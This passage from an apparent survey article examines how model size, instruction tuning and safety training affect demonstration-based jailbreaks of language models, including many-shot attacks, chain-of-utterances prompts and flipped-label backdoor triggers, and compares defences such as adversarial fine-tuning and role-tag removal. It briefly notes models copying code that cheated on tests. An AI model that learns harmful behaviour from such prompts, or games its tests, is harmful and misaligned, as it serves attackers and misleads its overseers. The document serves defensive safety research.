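Here $f$ is the chance that the model picks up what the attacker wants, $s$ is the chance that safety training then stops it, and $c$ is the chance that it can carry out the task if nothing stops it. Suppose a smaller model has an $f$ of 0.6 and a $c$ of 0.7, while both are 0.9 for a larger model. With no safety training, $A$ is 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.81 for the larger one. But if safety training stops the larger model half the time, its $A$ drops to about 0.41. So the argument requires evidence about safety training as well as obedience.

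It also treats following a pattern and following an order as one ability, although a model could improve at one and not the other.

### Open models in 2023

Four of the five series that Mo and colleagues attacked with advCoU came in several sizes: Vicuna (7, 13 and 33 billion parameters), MPT (7 and 30), Falcon (7 and 40) and Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70). The average attack success rate over the eight aspects rose with every increase in size within a series. If size made no difference and every ordering were equally likely, the probability of this result would be

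$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{144}$$

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the four series are not fully independent tests, because every model received the same prompts.

Stereotypes, sycophancy and privacy can have contributed almost nothing to the trend, because nearly every version scored close to 1 on them. The rise must come from the other five aspects, and on some of these a weak model can score low because it cannot do what the attacker asks. In the hallucination test, for example, if the model identifies the supported answer with probability $p$ and obeys the attacker, who wants the other one, with probability $o$, then

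$$\text{ASR} = op + (1-o)(1-p)$$

A model that obeys 90% of the time scores 0.50 if it can only guess which answer is right, and 0.82 if it identifies the right answer 90% of the time. The higher score reflects a real risk, because an attacker would prefer the more accurate model, but it does not show that larger models obey more often.

The size comparison is also weak evidence about safeguards, because Mo and colleagues used the base version of each series, and a base model has no refusal training to overcome. The exception is Vicuna, which they count as a base model although its developers had fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations. In the other three series, larger models continued a harmful script more successfully, but this does not show whether larger chat models are worse at resisting one.

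Comparisons between series are even weaker evidence. Llama 2 had the highest average score of the five, and Mo and colleagues point out that it was arguably also the best at ordinary language tasks. But its average includes a 70-billion-parameter model, while Mistral had only a 7-billion-parameter version. The series also differed in training data and methods.

The evidence that instruction tuning increases vulnerability comes from Falcon and Mistral, whose instruct versions had higher average scores than their base versions. Mo and colleagues attribute this to training that prioritized instruction following and, in Mistral's case, added no safeguards. They also mention that Falcon-instruct learned from web text that may contain biases, but the base version did too, so this cannot easily explain the difference. The chat versions of MPT and Llama 2, whose training included safety data, scored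 lower than their base versions, so instruction tuning does not always make a model more vulnerable to this attack.

Part of the increase in Falcon and Mistral could come from the scoring. For most aspects, a program looked for fixed answers such as "not wrong", which a base model's rambling output may never contain. Instruction tuning would then raise the score by making the answers easier to recognise. This can't have affected every test, since even the base models scored near 1 on stereotypes, where the program looked for agreement.

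### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues found GPT-4 easier to mislead than the older, smaller GPT-3.5 in several tests. They suggest that GPT-4 follows misleading instructions more precisely. With an ordinary system message, the most toxic of 25 continuations had an average toxicity rating of 0.37 for GPT-3.5 and 0.38 for GPT-4. With an adversarial system message, the averages were 0.86 and 0.94.

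The gap was wider for stereotypes. One system message told the models that offensive statements were acceptable, and another also told them to be biased against a named group. Switching from the first to the second raised the average rate of agreement with stereotypes by 35 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 54 for GPT-4.

However, Wang and colleagues mention concerns that GPT-3.5 paid little attention to system messages, which is why they put the task descriptions for their classification tests in user messages. If GPT-3.5 partly ignored the system message that contained the attack, its lower score on stereotypes reflects how it treats system messages more than how well it follows instructions in general. This problem affects the toxicity test less because the user message repeated the adversarial instructions.

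The backdoor tests are better evidence about demonstrations because the corrupted examples appeared as ordinary user and assistant messages. In the arrangement described earlier, a nonsense word misled GPT-4 about three times as often as GPT-3.5. In another arrangement, all 16 examples contained the trigger and the label "positive", and the attack succeeded 71% of the time on GPT-4 and 55% on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still labelled 94% of ordinary reviews correctly, while GPT-3.5's accuracy on them fell to 76%. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 treated the trigger as an extra feature, whereas the examples confused GPT-3.5.

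Other results point the opposite way. A near-copy of the question with a different answer did not generally mislead either model, and spurious correlations misled GPT-3.5 more often than GPT-4. One set of examples paired a type of relative clause with the answer "follows". Compared with giving no examples, this widened the difference in GPT-3.5's accuracy on the two kinds of question from 10 percentage points to 23, and narrowed GPT-4's from 9 to 1.

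These findings make sense if GPT-4 is better at working out which rule best explains the examples. In the backdoor tests, the attacker's rule explained labels that would otherwise be wrong. In the tests of spurious correlations, every label was correct, so the true rule also explained the examples, and GPT-4 could use it. A model that learns better from examples would then be more vulnerable to false labels but less vulnerable to spurious correlations.

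Two models are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, and the models differed in training as well as scale.

### Learning flipped labels

Tests with swapped labels measure more directly whether larger models are better at following a bad pattern. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class on six tasks, each with two possible answers, and flipped a growing share of the labels. The test questions kept their true labels, so a model that ignored the flipped examples would stay accurate, and one that adopted the reversed rule would score below the 50% expected from guessing.

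The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label in the demonstrations was flipped. Reversing all of its original predictions would have given 9.7%, so the model had mostly learned the reversed labeling. Small models barely changed their answers. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override the usual meaning of a label.

That conclusion is partly circular because of how it defines "large". None of the GPT-3 models scored clearly below random guessing, so Jerry Wei and colleagues classed all of them as small, including the one with 175 billion parameters. They also didn't know the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM models offer a better comparison because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters shared the same training data and procedure. These models showed a similar trend. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context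 Learning Differently?* (2024) later found that flipped labels affected larger models more in several families, both with and without instruction tuning.

Flipped labels can also mislead smaller models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that they usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reaches the opposite conclusion about models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, but its main measure counts a prediction only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. These always differ, so the measure is zero for any model and could not have detected an effect.

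In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight ordinary examples but only 47.4% after eight flipped ones. The flipped examples made it no better than guessing, but they did not teach it the reversed rule. GPT-3's largest version, with more than 20 times as many parameters, also fell to about the level of guessing in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the tasks and numbers of examples differed, but size alone evidently does not determine how far false labels can mislead a model.

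The result for instruction tuning is stronger evidence against the argument from obedience. Jerry Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, but Flan-PaLM never did worse than guessing. Instruction tuning made the models less likely to adopt a false pattern.

Instruction tuning had not made the models worse at learning patterns in general. When the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 percentage points. Tuning improved the model's ability to learn from examples, but it strengthened the model's existing sense of what "positive" and "negative" mean even more. Harmful demonstrations may work differently, since they compete with trained behavior rather than the meanings of words. Still, a model can become both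 better at following instructions and harder to mislead with examples.

### Many-shot attacks on one model family

In 2024, Anil and colleagues tested the effect of size more cleanly by comparing models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. All of them had been fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, whereas most of the models in the advCoU size comparison were base models. Larger models tended to need fewer harmful demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer.

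The difference lay partly in the exponent $\alpha$ of the power law described earlier. If the lower limit $K$ is zero, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down from its one-demonstration level $C$ to a target $L$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In the earlier example, halving the starting value took 32 demonstrations with $\alpha = 0.2$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it takes only $2^4 = 16$, so a modest gain in learning speed can halve the length of the attack.

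This is the best evidence for the claim about size, because the models came from one family and the attack used demonstrations without an instruction to misbehave. But it covers only one developer's models from 2023. Small models can also be vulnerable, as Mistral 7B and four other models were in the personality test.

### Comparisons since 2025

Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that larger Llama models were more vulnerable to very long prompts. Meaningless text often worked as well as harmful demonstrations, and the models mostly resisted when the prompt's explicit instruction was safe. These results do not support the idea that larger models copy harmful examples more readily. The size effect could come from larger models following instructions more closely or from weaker safeguards in long prompts.

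Liu and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 with eight examples of harmful financial advice. On general questions, 2.7% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter models. These rates are too low to reveal a trend, and they measure whether bad advice spreads to other subjects, not whether a model complies with harmful requests.

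Studies of other jailbreaks disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) reports that larger models were about 8 to 12 percentage points easier to attack and attributes this to better instruction following. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) also found larger models more vulnerable in most families, but less vulnerable in Llama 3, which it tentatively attributes to newer safety data for the larger model. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in three families were middle-sized.

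*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that vulnerability fell steeply with size in the Llama and Qwen families. The paper calls parameter count an unreliable guide to vulnerability because Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral did not fit this pattern. The attacks placed harmful requests inside public jailbreak templates, so they did not specifically test demonstrations.

In that study, the templates raised the log-odds of success by 1.7 to 2.9 for every model. A rise of 2.3 multiplies the odds by about 10, which would take one model from 2% to 17% and another from 20% to 71%, a much larger gain in percentage points. Whether an attack seems to affect small models more than large ones may therefore depend on whether researchers compare percentages or odds.

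### Separating size, obedience and safety training

Within a single family, larger models often learn faster from demonstrations, which can make them easier to attack if their safety training does not also improve. In Bhardwaj and Poria's tests of the original chain-of-utterances prompt, the effect of size varied by family. The attack success rate was about 22 percentage points higher on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat than on the 7-billion one, but it did not rise with size for StableBeluga or Vicuna. The smaller models in those two families were already so vulnerable that the rate had little room to rise.

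An attacker who can write instructions benefits from a model that follows them closely, as GPT-4 did when told which label to attach to a trigger. But a developer can use the same skill as a defence. Liu and colleagues stopped their attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro with a system message that marked the inserted text as untrusted evidence. Better instruction following could therefore protect a model against harmful demonstrations, if the model gives priority to the developer's instruction and the attacker cannot change it.

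Safety training can make a larger difference than size. With the chain-of-utterances prompt, Vicuna and Llama 2-chat differed by 61 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and by about 36 at 13 billion. Both gaps are larger than the one between the two sizes of Llama 2-chat. Parameter count cannot explain the difference between the two families, but safety training isn't the only cause, because their base models also differed.

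Recent models can also be vulnerable. In the 2026 tests, harmful advice in the prompt affected Gemini 3.1 Pro far more than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. The ranking depends on the behaviour tested. GPT-5.5 almost never copied code that cheated on its tests, while Claude Opus 4.7 often did.

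## Training that reduces the effect

The earliest evidence that training can protect a model against advCoU comes from two 2023 chat models. Mo and colleagues found that MPT-chat and Llama 2-chat had lower average attack success rates than their base versions, while the instruct versions of Falcon and Mistral had higher rates than theirs. Later researchers compared particular training steps, and some trained models on the attack itself. They disagree about whether such training stops a model from learning bad behavior from its prompt or only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt.

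### Two chat models and their base versions

MPT-chat's developers fine-tuned it on several instruction datasets and HH-RLHF, a dataset meant to make models more helpful and less harmful. Llama 2-chat was trained on instruction data, then through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback. These rounds used rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers and is trained on the one with the highest predicted reward, and proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

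Each chat model differs from its base version in all of this training at once. Mo and colleagues did not test a Llama 2 that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the safety data from that of the instruction data or the reinforcement learning. Falcon-instruct and Mistral-instruct come closest to a control, because they learned to follow instructions without similar safeguards. But they also had different base models and instruction data.

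The average also hides how uneven the protection was. If $n$ scores have a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, no single score can be lower than

$$\mu - s\sqrt{n-1}$$

The 19 versions averaged 0.999 on stereotypes with a standard deviation of 0.001, so even allowing for rounding, every version must have scored at least 0.99, including both safety-trained ones. By the same calculation, the minimum is 0.99 for false sums and about 0.98 for privacy. Safety training therefore made almost no difference to these three aspects, and the lower averages must come from the other five. The false sums and privacy questions were weak tests of misconduct. The stereotype result is more worrying, because a model trained to be harmless should decline to endorse an insult.

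### SAFE-ALIGN

Bhardwaj and Poria trained models themselves, which allowed them to include a control. Their method, SAFE-ALIGN, starts from Vicuna-7B and uses conversations about harmful questions. ChatGPT generated the 1,960 questions and wrote both sides of each conversation. One character tried to get the harmful information indirectly, for instance through harmless preliminary questions or a fictional scenario, and the other stayed helpful without providing it. This produced 9,536 safe conversations with about 66,000 turns. They then used the RED-EVAL prompt to get harmful versions of the answers, which gave 7,356 harmful conversations.

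The first version of the trained model, Starling (blue), was trained only on safe material. Its training set contained 7,356 of the safe conversations, 13,434 ordinary questions with helpful answers, and 20,790 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection that Vicuna's developers also used. The ShareGPT conversations were included to keep the model from forgetting its other skills. Training adjusted the model only on the assistant's replies, not on the questioner's words.

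The second version, Starling (blue-red), began with 200 steps that also used the harmful conversations. These steps minimized

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{x \in B} \ell(x) \;-\; \lambda_2\!\!\sum_{\substack{x \in R \\ \ell(x) \leq 1}}\!\! \ell(x) \;+\; \lambda_1\!\!\sum_{\substack{x \in R \\ \ell(x) > 1}}\!\! \ell(x)\right]$$

where $B$ and $R$ are the safe and harmful conversations in a batch, $N$ is their total number, and $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood of the assistant's replies. The first term makes safe replies more probable. The second has a minus sign, so it makes harmful replies less probable.

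Bhardwaj and Poria added the third term because lowering the probability of harmful replies without limit made the model stop producing text. Once the loss on a harmful reply exceeds 1, this term raises the reply's probability again, and with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ it has ten times the weight of the term that lowers it. A harmful reply that Vicuna already found improbable would therefore have trained the model towards harm from the first step. After 200 steps, they dropped the harmful conversations and trained as before.

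The control in the table below is Vicuna trained further on ShareGPT conversations alone. The HHH benchmark checks which of two answers a model assigns a higher probability, and contains about 50 such comparisons for harmlessness. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, while MMLU and BBH test knowledge and problem-solving. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Measure | Vicuna-7B | ShareGPT only | Starling (blue) | Starling (blue-red) |
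|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-EVAL attack success | 87.5 | 86.0 | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| Reworded RED-EVAL attack success | 91.5 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| HHH, harmlessness | 68.9 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 81.0 |
| HHH, average | 63.4 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.0 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 49.6 |
| MMLU | 47.2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| BBH | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.5 |

Training on safe conversations helped against the original attack. Starling (blue) gave harmful answers to 19 fewer of the 200 questions than the control did, a difference unlikely to be chance, but the attack still worked three times in four. With the longer, reworded prompt, the advantage shrank to two questions. Most of the improvement over Vicuna on that prompt came from the extra ShareGPT training, not from the safety data.

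The blue-red version had by far the best harmlessness score, yet RED-EVAL succeeded almost as often on it as on the control, so it is risky to judge safety training without an attack. Bhardwaj and Poria blame unstable training and report that training on the harmful conversations for more than 200 steps damaged the model's general ability. The loss term that makes some harmful replies more probable could be another cause.

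Usefulness fell only slightly. No version lost more than 0.7 points on MMLU, and the control lost as much as the safety-trained versions.

### One model after each stage of training

A better way to isolate the effect of a training step is to test the same model before and after it. Dai and Patel did this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* with three checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning. They again varied the number of benign demonstrations and fitted the same regression. A positive coefficient $\beta_2$ means that seeing the assistant help with ordinary requests makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful one.

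| Checkpoint | $\beta_2$ | p-value | Effect of 31 benign examples on the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.0919 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁹ | × 1.38 |
| After DPO | −0.0114 | 0.13 | × 0.96 |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.0118 | 0.11 | × 0.96 |

For the first checkpoint, 31 benign examples would raise a 40% compliance rate to about 48%. The model's tendency to refuse still seems to have been tied to how cooperative it was in general. After DPO, the effect was no longer detectable. Reinforcement learning lowered the overall compliance rate further, and benign examples still made no clear difference.

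The evidence for the change itself is convincing. The first coefficient is about 13 standard errors from zero and would remain significant even if the true standard errors were three times the regression's estimates.

However, the change applies only to benign demonstrations. Preference optimization apparently trained OLMo not to carry compliance over from ordinary requests to harmful ones, but harmful demonstrations, the basic form of the attack, still raised compliance in the finished model.

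The evidence also comes from one model family, trained once. Each stage introduced both new data and a new method, so the improvement could come from the DPO examples rather than from comparing pairs of answers. Supervised training on the preferred answers might have had the same effect. Finished models from other developers responded differently to benign examples, but most developers do not release intermediate checkpoints, so Dai and Patel could not check when those differences arose. The experiment can establish only that preference optimization coincides with the change. Dai and Patel describe it that way later in the paper, although they call it the critical stage in their abstract.

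### Raising the intercept

None of these comparisons reveals what happens when an attacker adds hundreds of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues addressed that question in 2024 by following the many-shot power law through training. With the lower limit $K$ set to zero, taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line:

$$\log(\text{negative log-likelihood}) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

Training could raise the intercept, $\log C$, which makes a harmful answer less probable at every length. Or it could reduce the slope $\alpha$, which makes each further demonstration less effective.

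Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. To see why this matters, suppose training doubles $C$. An attacker who used $n$ demonstrations before now needs $n'$, where

$$2C\,(n')^{-\alpha} = C\,n^{-\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n' = 2^{1/\alpha}\,n$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the attacker needs 32 times as many demonstrations. If 32 demonstrations lowered the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer from 8 to 4 before training, the attacker needs 1,024 to reach 4 afterwards. The required increase depends heavily on the slope.

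| Slope $\alpha$ | Increase in demonstrations that undoes a doubling of $C$ |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0.05 | About a million times |
| 0 | No number is enough |

A 32-fold increase is an obstacle in a product with a short context limit, and Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough there. But they point out that the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. An attacker can also add a second kind of jailbreak, which lowers the intercept again and shortens the prompt needed.

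Anil and colleagues then trained on the attack directly. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote harmless answers to many-shot attacks with up to ten demonstrations, and tested the model on attacks with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten demonstrations. Both methods made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but the slope stayed about the same, so the risk still grew with the length of the prompt. Changing the share of attacks in the reinforcement learning data, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

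A further test used prompts whose examples showed harmless answers. After enough supervised training, these examples no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave one by default. Harmful examples worked as well as before, so the training had not removed the model's ability to learn harmful answers from context.

### Training on attacks that end well

Ackerman and Panickssery reached a more optimistic conclusion in April 2025, although Panickssery had also worked on the earlier paper. They fine-tuned all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks in which a fictitious assistant insults the user or answers harmful questions. Each attack ended with a refusal or a polite reply, and they trained the model only on that final reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, included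 to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags. The other half put the whole dialogue inside one user message and marked the speakers with imitation tags, such as a word in brackets. The imitation tags prepared the model for applications that remove real tags from user input.

The researchers tested the model on new attacks with up to 48 demonstrations. Two of the four test sets came from the same sources as the training attacks, and the other two contained harmful requests from new sources. The fitted values imply that each slope below is the change in the logarithm of the per-token negative log-likelihood when the number of demonstrations doubles. These slopes are not on the same scale as $\alpha$. A negative slope means longer attacks work better.

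| Test set | Untrained, imitation tags | Trained, real tags | Trained, imitation tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, first new source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, second new source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults, same source as training | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

For insults, the untrained model's slope with real tags was also −0.013. Training removed the downward slope on three of the four sets. On the fourth, longer attacks still made harmful answers more likely, even though the training data included requests from that source.

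The numbers look small because they are per-token averages. If the average negative log-likelihood falls by 0.1 per token, the log-probability of a 100-token answer rises by 10, which makes the answer about 22,000 times as probable.

The difference is clearer in the text the models wrote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply to the longest attacks was appropriate. These attacks had 48 demonstrations, or 28 in the set from the second new source. The table gives the percentage of replies judged appropriate, with a range where the judges differed.

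| Test set | Real tags, untrained | Real tags, trained | Imitation tags, untrained | Imitation tags, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source | 54–56 | 98 | 99 | 97–98 |
| Harmful requests, first new source | 71 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, second new source | 78–79 | 96 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Insults | 3–4 | 97–100 | 27–46 | 98–99 |

When shown 48 examples of insults, the model insulted the user almost every time before training and almost never after it. The model also improved on harmful requests from new sources, which suggests that it had not simply memorised which requests to refuse.

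### What the training cost

Training a model to refuse after suspicious examples could make it refuse harmless requests too. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The trained model refused fewer of them than the original model did, and it refused harmful requests at least as often.

The model also kept its ability to learn from harmless examples, at least on one task. Each prompt showed sequences of ones and zeros followed by the words "odds" and "evens", without explaining the rule, and the trained model inferred the rule as well as the original did. But the task is similar to the number puzzles in the training set, so the result doesn't show that the model would still pick up an unusual tone or persona from examples when a user has a legitimate reason to ask for one.

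The training slightly changed how the model converses. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference well within chance. But when the two judges compared the models' replies in long, harmless conversations, they preferred the original model's. On one set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original's reply 53% of the time and the trained model's 22% of the time. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. However, its refusals were more specific, and the judges usually preferred them to the original's brief ones. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would correct the change in style.

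### Removing role tags

The company that hosts a model can defend it without training by deleting any special role tokens from the user's text, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. In the tests on Llama, this alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but the model without defensive training still insulted the user in more than half of its replies to the insult attacks.

Anil and colleagues had found the opposite on Claude 2.0. Changing the tags left the slope about the same but seemed to make the attack stronger. They suggest that safety training had not covered the unfamiliar formats. They also found that, as a prompt continued, the model's representation of the substitute tags came to resemble that of real ones. If other models do the same, they could learn what the new tags mean from a long enough prompt.

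Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that Llama-3.1-8B may have resisted some attacks in their experiments only because it could not interpret the imitation tags. A larger model might be able to interpret them, so removing tags could protect it less.

The method also does not protect an open model that an attacker runs privately, or an interface that lets developers submit assistant messages. It suits a chat service in which everything the user types belongs in a single user message.

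### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slopes to including attacks with imitation tags in the training set. They report that without those attacks, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training data. This is plausible because varied tags would make the model less likely to learn to distrust only one format.

The two studies also differ in whether they tested on longer attacks than they trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 49 harmful answers, or 8 to 65 insults, and tested on up to 48 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30. A model could learn to ignore bad examples at the lengths it was trained on and still follow them in longer attacks, in which case both results would be right.

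The Llama results show a sign of this limit. On the set where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the trained model would begin to fail at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this safely out of reach because they worked within a context of 8,192 tokens. But in 2026 Chen and colleagues attacked the same model with up to 256 demonstrations, so its context window is not a reliable barrier.

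The two studies also used different models, a Claude model from 2023 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 2024, and the earlier study found that larger models learn faster from demonstrations. To settle the question, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on either short or long attacks, each with and without imitation tags, and then test every copy on prompts several times longer than any used in its training. The Llama experiment shows that training can flatten the curve over the range it covers, but not that the curve stays flat beyond that range.

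### Attacks that the training did not include

A defence is more useful if it also works against attacks its designers did not anticipate. Chen and colleagues compared two methods that train models on multi-turn safety conversations: MTSA, which uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, and MUSE, which uses DPO. Neither method's training is likely to have included many-shot attacks. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench attacks that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. PANDAS is a stronger form of many-shot jailbreaking, while Crescendo and X-Teaming lead a model towards harm over several turns.

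| Attack | No defence | MTSA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 63.5 | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| PANDAS | 68.0 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| Crescendo | 77.0 | 34.5 | 31.0 |
| X-Teaming | 60.0 | 27.0 | 24.5 |

Both methods cut the success rate by more than half, including for attacks made of demonstrations. Across two models, two benchmarks and four attacks, the remaining success rate was always between 36% and 45% of the original. Attacks that work in such different ways would normally respond less uniformly, so the figures warrant an independent check. The tests of the trained models used only one attack length, so they don't measure the slope.

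These methods had worse side effects than Ackerman and Panickssery's. MUSE raised Llama's rate of unnecessary refusals from 9.0% to 28.0% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 17.0% on OKTest. Llama's average score on seven ability tests fell from 33.9 to 32.1 with MUSE and to 31.3 with MTSA. Over-refusal may have differed because Ackerman and Panickssery mixed ordinary conversations into the training data and changed the weights only slightly. But the two studies used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

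Teaching a model to recognise roles seems to help only a little. Ackerman and Panickssery added one signal to the model's activations for user text and a different one for assistant text, then trained the model to pick out the tokens that carried the assistant's signal. The model learned to do this perfectly, but the skill did not help it resist many-shot attacks. Training the model on the fictitious assistant's replies as well as the proper final answer flattened the slopes much further. Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned this approach because those replies were harmful and the model might have learned to produce them.

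Training a model to rank conflicting instructions by role, as OpenAI did in 2024, may do little against examples that contain no instructions. It could help against prompts like advCoU, which combine examples with instructions, but only if those instructions come from a less trusted role than the one the model should obey.

GPT-OSS-20B barely responded to harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it against many-shot attacks, but they had no earlier checkpoint with which to test this. The model was less resistant to prompts that asked it to continue harmful advice.

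### Conduct other than refusal

Most of this work measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, but refusing is the wrong response for several aspects of trustworthiness. More refusal training would not teach a model to predict incomes accurately from biased examples, or to do the arithmetic after it sees an assistant accept false sums.

The insult experiment comes closest to testing this. The final questions were harmless, so the model had to give an ordinary, polite answer after dozens of rude ones. It learned to do so almost every time, which means that training on attacks that end with a good answer can teach a model to ignore bad examples and still respond. But because the training included insults, the experiment doesn't show that the model would also ignore examples of other kinds of misconduct.

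In 2023, Mo and colleagues similarly recommended training on examples in which the model rejects malicious instructions or ignores misleading ones. For fairness, such an example might contain skewed income predictions followed by an accurate prediction. For privacy, it might show an assistant revealing customers' phone numbers and then protecting the next customer's. Developers would also need examples in which following the pattern is correct, or the model might learn to distrust demonstrations in general.
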